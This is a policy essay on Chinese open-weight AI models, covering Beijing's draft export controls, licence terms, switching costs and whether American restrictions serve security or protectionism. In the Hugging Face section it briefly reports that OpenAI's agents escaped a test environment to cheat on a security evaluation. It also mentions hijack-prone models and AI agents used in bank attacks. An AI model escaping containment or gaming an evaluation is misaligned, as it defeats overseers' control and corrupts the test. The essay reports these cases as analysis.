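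China's draft export controls set thresholds for large models of 10^26 computing operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Shivam lists a separate control on models trained on important Chinese data. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) instead describes a combined test, under which a model must be trained on such data and also be very large or highly ranked. The combined test would cover far fewer models, although Chinese regulators define "important data" broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy or social stability.

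Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both pass the two-trillion mark. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K2.5 fall well short of it.

The leaderboard test would be awkward to apply to open-weight models, because testers often rank a model only once people can use it, and by then its weights may already be public. But a developer can offer a model online before releasing its weights. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, and K3 topped a coding leaderboard in between. A regulator could step in during such a gap.

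The draft has large exemptions. It doesn't cover open-source technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for exports that involve open-source AI. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute whom Shivam cites, says it is unclear what this means in practice. The controls also wouldn't cover access through APIs, websites and apps. Deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export, but it might be licensed automatically if the Chinese provider owns the servers.

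If Beijing applied the controls strictly, foreign customers could still use Moonshot's API but might not get the weights of its next model. They would go from running copies they control to using a service that China can cut off and whose operator can read their data.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register any transfer of the 40 technologies in advance since 16 October, including transfers already under way. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for it in earlier revisions and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. The rule covers licensing a technology abroad, but it is unclear whether uploading weights to an American repository counts. The House committees' report, published five days after the consultation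 closed, mentions only that Beijing has "reportedly considered" restricting access to its most advanced models.

### Would Beijing use the controls as leverage?

The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to stop criminals and other hostile groups from using the technology against infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The catalogue's history suggests the controls may also serve as leverage. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which China's dominance gives Beijing leverage over other countries. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the list after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

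Chinese officials had discussed limits on AI models for months. In July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring public release, according to a Reuters report summarised by CNAS (2026). Chinese legal scholars had proposed sorting models into tiers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, describes one such scheme, which would require only a filing for basic models and a security assessment for frontier ones, and would in principle keep models that bear on national security closed.

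China also has strong reasons to keep publishing model weights. Cheung and Wang quote DeepSeek's founder as telling investors that China has 5 percent of America's computing power, so Chinese developers benefit when outsiders use their own hardware to improve and run Chinese models. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers tune their products. A director at Z.ai said that American customers "just don't accept your API", so the company would not reach that market without open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, expects officials to curb releases only when security risks they can't reduce outweigh these benefits. By August they had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

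A cut-off would also be hard to repeat, because customers denied one release would start moving to other suppliers and could keep using the old weights in the meantime.

The House committees object that China gives away models that can build cyberattacks, but they also warn that China may one day withhold its best models. A strict licensing rule would ease the first concern but worsen the second.

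### Licences that charge large users

Commercial terms have changed more than export law. Under Kimi K2.5's licence, large products had to display the model's name. Under Kimi K3's, large hosts must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Webster reports that Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, then published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model and followed Moonshot in seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue. The foreword to the joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee presents such terms as the start of a shift from cheap adoption to costly dependence.

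The new terms mostly affect hosts and apply only to new versions. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which cannot be revoked for users who follow its conditions. A host that finds the K3 agreement too expensive can keep serving K2.5, but its customers do not get the newer model's improvements. Charging large users is also ordinary business, and Sharma notes that Meta's Llama licence has its own restrictive commercial clause. The Chinese clauses would become a political tool only if Beijing told developers whom to refuse, and nobody has reported that.

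### What it costs to switch

The best evidence on switching away from Chinese models is what DoorDash told the House committees. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reported it, though its writer had read only about 20 of the House report's 50 pages. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families in more than trivial use, with a threshold of $5,000 in running costs. The company said that replacing a Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

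These are the company's own estimates, given to lawmakers who were considering restrictions. It had a reason to sound flexible, to calm them, and a reason to stress the difficulty, to discourage a ban. The split is still plausible. A model that answers general requests is easy to swap because another one accepts the same text. A model inside a larger system is harder to replace because the surrounding software is built for answers in a certain form, and engineers have to adjust and retest each part.

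Using many models protects DoorDash if one developer changes its terms, but not if an export rule applies to every Chinese developer at once.

According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and a fine-tuned model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If Airbnb switched models, it would lose the fine-tuning but keep the cases it trained on, which it could use to adapt another base model.

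Cursor has more to redo, because most of the computing power behind its Composer models went into its own training on top of Kimi. Mint reports that Cursor plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese models, and the plan sets no date. But Cursor is unusually well placed to switch, because its parent company, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train. SpaceX bought Cursor in August at a valuation of $60 billion. A start-up with ten engineers and a fine-tuned Qwen model has no such parent, though it probably also has less to rebuild.

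### The comparison with Huawei and ZTE

The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. In Sharma's account of what the delay cost, Congress later set aside $1.9 billion to remove the equipment, approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

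Some of this applies to Chinese AI models, which are also cheap and good enough, have state support, and are spreading faster than Washington can respond. The foreword adds that a renamed derivative of a model is harder to trace than a radio.

Replacing a model does not involve the costs that carriers faced. They had to buy new hardware and send crews to each site, while a company replacing a model changes software it already controls. The foreword itself gives "months of work" as the time needed to replace derivatives, which matches the top of DoorDash's range.

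| | Huawei or ZTE equipment | Downloaded model | Developer's online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier disable or degrade what the customer already has? | Partly, by withholding parts and updates | No | Yes |
| Does removal need work on site? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the customer find it? | Yes | Not always, if a supplier renamed it | Not always, if a gateway or an application hides it |
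| What does replacement involve? | A $4.98 billion programme | From almost no work to about six months per model at DoorDash | Similar work, with no old copy to use meanwhile |

The $5 billion also doesn't measure Huawei's leverage, because American taxpayers paid it after their own government ordered the equipment out, and Huawei had not threatened to withdraw anything. A sudden American ban on Chinese models would impose similar costs. For the three companies in the investigation, a ban from Washington is arguably a more likely reason to switch than a cut-off from Beijing.

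Sharma argues that the comparison fails for the weights but holds for the chips, cloud services, financing and training courses that Chinese companies sell or offer alongside them. American companies mostly run Chinese models on American clouds, so this part of the comparison applies mainly abroad.

### The proposed American alternative

The House report's first group of recommendations includes a national open-weight AI initiative. As Uren describes it, the government would give qualified American developers public computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would become reliable early customers. The government could also run a prize contest like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would look for a lawful way to train open models on the outputs of leading closed ones, which amounts to authorised distillation.

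Meta, Nvidia, Google and Thinking Machines have already published American open models, and the French company Mistral AI has published some in Europe. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, announced in March 2026, brings together Mistral, Thinking Machines, the Indian company Sarvam and others to pool data and computing power for open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American open weights, which would shield those who meet its conditions from liability.

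Chinese models are ahead on most comparisons. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, finds that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trail them on tests of coding, agent work and general ability. The House report puts the best American open model tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, with six Chinese models above it. The other three above it must be closed American models or models from third countries.

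The price figures mostly compare different things. Uren quotes the report's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones, but that is the most extreme case among models accessed through an API. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Neither figure shows that an American open model would be expensive. Running costs depend mainly on a model's size and design, so an American open model similar to Kimi K3 in both should cost a host about as much to run. American developers lack an open model that performs as well as Kimi K3 for the same running cost.

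Public computing power may not fix that. Cheung and Wang note that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. The United States has the machines, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money by keeping their best weights private. Public machines would help universities and smaller developers, who have a reason to publish their models but can't afford to train them.

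Authorised distillation could do more. If the committees are right that Chinese developers advanced quickly by training on American models' outputs, American open developers could do the same legally. But OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping to build free rivals to their own products, and Uren expects them to lobby hard against it. Unless Congress paid or compelled them, this part of the plan would depend on their voluntary cooperation.

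Even without a subsidy, Nvidia has a commercial reason to publish models, because every company that runs one needs chips. Its models would still leave users dependent on a single supplier, though American courts and regulators have jurisdiction over it.

### Would an American model be safer from backdoors?

Using an American model lowers the risk from one kind of attacker, a developer acting on the Chinese state's orders, because Chinese intelligence law doesn't bind Nvidia or Meta. If American investigators suspected a domestic developer, they could also subpoena its training records and question its staff, which they can't do with a developer in Hangzhou.

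Using American models would not remove the risks from poisoned web text and tampered copies, and a foreign agent can get a job at an American laboratory. An American model can also inherit faults from Chinese training data, as Inkling might have from Kimi, or be easy to hijack, as Nemotron was in Gray Swan's tests.

The initiative could reduce these risks more than domestic origin alone would. A government that lends developers computers can set conditions, such as publishing the training data or allowing spot checks of the training run. These would give users evidence about how a developer trained its model, which the model's country of origin doesn't provide.

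### Countries where both suppliers are foreign

For a ministry in Malaysia or Ethiopia, American and Chinese models are both foreign, and the United States can cut off supply. It did so on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department, worried about cyberattacks, shut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, the order was aimed at foreign users and has since been reversed, and executives worried about its effect on American sales abroad. R Street notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2, with downloadable weights, the day after the shutoff.

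The Chinese offer carried less risk of withdrawal. A country that had downloaded GLM-5.2 would have kept it through any later dispute, while one that relied on Anthropic's service lost access to the company's newest models overnight.

These countries also have reason to worry about backdoors from either the United States or China, since both have intelligence agencies that might want access. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries, as journalists revealed in 2020. Given that history, these governments have no obvious reason to treat a model's American origin as a guarantee against backdoors.

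These countries risk depending more on the financing and infrastructure bundled with a model than on its weights. Sharma recounts that in 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national phone network, without asking for economic reforms. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia awarded the contracts without competition and took on more than a decade of repayments. It split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

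Beijing is now making models part of its diplomacy. In July, 29 countries became founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor who expects countries that accept open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them.

Some governments hedge against depending on one supplier. Singapore's national programme built a recent model on Qwen, and Sharma reports that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. The hedge works only while switching is easy, and switching gets harder with each tool, fine-tuned model and trained engineer tied to one model family. India has the same exposure, since Shivam expects the Chinese draft to make future releases less certain for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. A strong American open model would help all of these countries,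 even though it would be foreign to them, because they could download and keep it and because a second open supplier would weaken the first one's threats.

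## Do the restrictions serve security or protect domestic companies?

Security explains the limits on use in government systems better than protectionism does. A general ban on private use is harder to defend, because it would barely reduce most of the harms its supporters cite and would push customers towards American companies that sell closed models. Two of those companies lobbied for restrictions, according to press reports. Many companies that oppose restrictions also profit from the models they defend, so the companies' motives can't settle the question. It is more useful to ask what a restriction would do about each harm.

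### Who would gain from a ban

The argument that the restrictions are protectionist starts with price. The House committees put American API prices at up to 30 times Chinese ones. At that ratio, a start-up that spends $10,000 a month on a Chinese model would pay $300,000 for the same number of tokens from an American one. At the five-to-one ratio that the R Street Institute gives for GLM-5.2, it would pay $50,000. The committees didn't evaluate the cost of self-hosting, as Uren points out, so neither figure applies to a company that runs the weights itself.

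After a ban, some of these customers would pay the higher price to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and others would discontinue their own products. American hosts would lose the fees they earn from running Chinese models. A ban would therefore help some American companies and hurt others.

Low prices also worry people with no stake in the market, because they help the models spread quickly. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that Chinese developers saved money by training on the outputs of American models. The agencies call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of that data. If they are right, American companies paid for part of the work behind the low prices. That could justify a lawsuit or a trade penalty, but it doesn't make a model more dangerous to the organisation that runs it.

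### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Pressure for restrictions grew after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for limits on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's reporting, adds that five people said the two companies had raised concerns about Chinese open models with regulators. The sources are anonymous, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, repeats a stronger claim that Axios attributed to a source close to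 the administration, that leading AI companies or their allies ask for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

OpenAI's public statements were friendlier to open models. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that having more models was good and that he had taken no part in talks with the administration about a ban, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a CNBC story in Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI later signed a letter from technology companies against restrictions, and told the New York Times that progress in Chinese models was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, weakened the case for sanctions by writing that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

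Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper and did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. He disagreed with the signatories' claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He asked for strong chip controls, action against Chinese companies that misuse American models, and mandatory testing of both open and closed models.

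The lobbying reports and the companies' statements are nearly all compatible. Brockman spoke only for himself and only about a ban. Amodei denied seeking a ban on open weights but openly asked for other measures against Chinese developers. The letter that OpenAI signed never mentions China. Its signatories oppose "premature restrictions on open models" but accept targeted legal action against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed ones, so OpenAI could sign it and still ask the White House to punish Moonshot. American lobbying disclosures wouldn't show what either company asked for, because they list the subjects a company raised but not its position. Judging by the reports, both companies probably encouraged limits on Chinese models. The claim that either asked for a ban on open weights rests on Axios's unnamed source, who did not identify a company in the passage Uren cites.

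### The companies that opposed restrictions

Start-ups wrote first, on 22 July, when the Little Tech Association sent a letter to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The start-up investor Y Combinator signed it with 178 other founders and companies. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they warned a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic. They also cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who answered used open-weight models in their products. An Atlantic Council article that quotes the survey says it covered founders in the group's own network. The survey also counted all open-weight models, so it doesn't show how many start-ups depend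 on Chinese ones. The article's author, who opposes a ban, is a partner at a venture firm that invests in AI.

Large technology companies published their letter two days later, with 25 initial signatories including Nvidia, Meta and IBM. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Google and Amazon, had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Most of the well-known signatories have something to gain. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell cloud services, as do smaller hosts such as Fireworks AI and Together AI. DoorDash uses Chinese models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups. CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when prompts contained certain political words, also signed.

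The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money, with security added on. He may be right about the companies' motives, but that doesn't show that the security claims are false.

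### Harms that don't need a backdoor

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) makes the broadest security case, covering military and cyber operations, censorship and espionage, and economic dependence. It argues that the most serious risks come from a political system that doesn't separate the state from private companies, and that widespread use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". On this view, a model's origin is itself a risk. Limits on American users would reduce their dependence on Chinese models and their exposure to slanted answers, but would not stop the Chinese military or police from using the same models.

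In their September advisory, the three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used shared subscriptions and resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had published R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates to its models, but that would not explain the agencies' dates.

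Restricting American users would do little to prevent distillation. It would reduce what the developers earn from American hosts and API customers, but companies that download free weights usually pay them nothing. The agencies' three recommendations are that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers they receive. If a Chinese developer trains on the altered answers, the resulting errors may affect American companies that run its model.

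UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber capability in July on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

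The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network that had no defenders and would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

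These scores understate K3's value to an ordinary criminal, who may get more use from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses. The testers had switched off the American developers' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The British institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

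Criminals would ignore a ban on American users, and the ban wouldn't reach attackers abroad, but it could have a small effect through hosting. Few criminals can run a model of K3's size themselves, so a rule requiring American hosts to check their customers would close one source of access, though Moonshot's own service and foreign hosts would remain.

The South Korean bank breaches hit seven financial firms and affected more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI models to look for weaknesses in a network. Researchers who found the attacker's files concluded that they probably belonged to a Chinese speaker motivated by money, and did not link the attack to a government.

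Limits on American users would probably have made no difference to the attacks on Korean banks. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that the attacker ran the operation from a server in Hong Kong and probably reached DeepSeek's model through a proxy or reseller. For some of the work, the attacker used GLM-5.3 and an American model, xAI's Grok 4.6, in Anthropic's Claude Code. ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), so the attacker had substitutes. The breached systems served loan brokers and employees and had weaker protection than the banks' core networks, so securing them better would have helped more than any rule about models.

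### How Hugging Face used a Chinese model for defence

A Chinese model helped Hugging Face investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test environment to cheat on a security evaluation. Hugging Face needed to give an AI model the real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's.

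Uren quotes the company as saying that analysis agents using GLM-5.2, the model it used instead, went through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen or exposed credentials and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

The episode is strong evidence against a ban that would cover defenders, but it doesn't show that the model had to be Chinese. A capable American open-weight model with loose safeguards might have worked as well, and Hugging Face's account doesn't compare the two. Closed-model companies can give approved defenders access with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for leading security firms, but a company under attack may not have approval when it needs it. Hugging Face also has an interest in the outcome, since it hosts the models and signed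 the July letter.

Self-hosting can also be safer for ordinary work. Pierre Baque, whose company sells design software to manufacturers, told Nikkei Asia (in an article republished by KrASIA) that many European and American manufacturers use Chinese open-weight models because they don't want to send critical data to OpenAI or Anthropic. If a ban left them with only closed services, they would send more of that data to outside servers.

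### Four questions to ask of a rule

Officials' motives are often mixed and hard to prove, while anyone can examine a rule's text and effects. Four questions help to show whether a rule fits a security purpose:

1. **Does it name a route of harm?** "Data reaches servers in China" is a route that officials can check. "Chinese AI threatens American leadership" describes a rivalry.
2. **Does it treat equal risks equally, whatever their origin?** A rule about hijacking that exempts Nvidia's easily hijacked Nemotron has some other purpose.
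3. **Is it no broader than the harm requires?** A rule against data leaks doesn't need to cover a model on a machine without internet access.
4. **Can a safe product satisfy it?** If no test, design or change of host would ever be enough, the rule excludes a supplier permanently.

In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that a government can't relabel a trade interest as a security interest, and that its measures need at least a plausible connection to the threat it cites. The United States rejects such review and holds that each country judges its own security needs.

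A serious objection to the charge of protectionism follows from CNAS's argument. Because tests can't rule out a backdoor, the law that binds a developer is relevant evidence, so a rule based on origin isn't automatically protectionist. This objection is strongest for backdoors and online services and weak for hijacking, where the attacker is an outsider and the developer's nationality makes no difference.

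A law that treats all developers equally on paper can still be protectionist. Suppose a law required every developer to monitor its users and to be able to withdraw a model after release. OpenAI and Anthropic could comply for their closed models, but no developer of an open-weight model could, whether in Hangzhou or in California. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that developers can't revoke or update weights after release. He is right, and this justifies testing the most capable models before release. But making the ability to revoke a model a condition for selling it would shut out small open models that pose no comparable danger. Such a law would pass the second question but fail the third and fourth.

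### Three measures

The answer differs among the Department of Homeland Security's 2026 order on DeepSeek, the Czech warning of 2025 and Senator Hawley's 2025 bill, which Congress has not passed.

| Measure | Names a route of harm? | Treats equal risks equally? | No broader than needed? | Can a safe product satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | Yes, mostly data sent to DeepSeek | No; it omits other Chinese developers | Narrow in whom it binds, vague about products | Only through an exception |
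| Czech warning on DeepSeek | Yes, contact with DeepSeek's servers | No; it covers one company | Yes | Yes, if the model runs locally without contact |
| Hawley bill | No; it applies to any AI technology from China | No; origin decides | No; it would cover offline copies and private users | No |

People can reasonably disagree about the last column for the DHS order. A defender can argue that a government buyer needn't accept a risk that no test can rule out. A critic can accept that and ask why agencies may still buy Alibaba's models. Protectionism is a poor explanation of the order because it leaves agencies free to buy those models and doesn't restrict private customers.

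The Czech warning best fits a security motive, and the country has no major AI developer of its own to protect. Someone worried mainly about data would change little in it, but someone worried about sabotage would find it too lenient, because a backdoor works just as well in a local copy.

Hawley's supporters can reply that the questions address the wrong harm. If the aim is to stop American money and skill from strengthening China's AI industry, origin is the right criterion. The bill's export ban would also cost American companies sales, so protecting them can't be the bill's only purpose. This argument is weakest in linking the ban on Chinese models to that aim. A firm that runs a free copy of Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba neither money nor data, though it may add to the model's reputation and improve the tools around it. Chip controls would slow Chinese developers more directly,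 and Nvidia would bear much of the cost.
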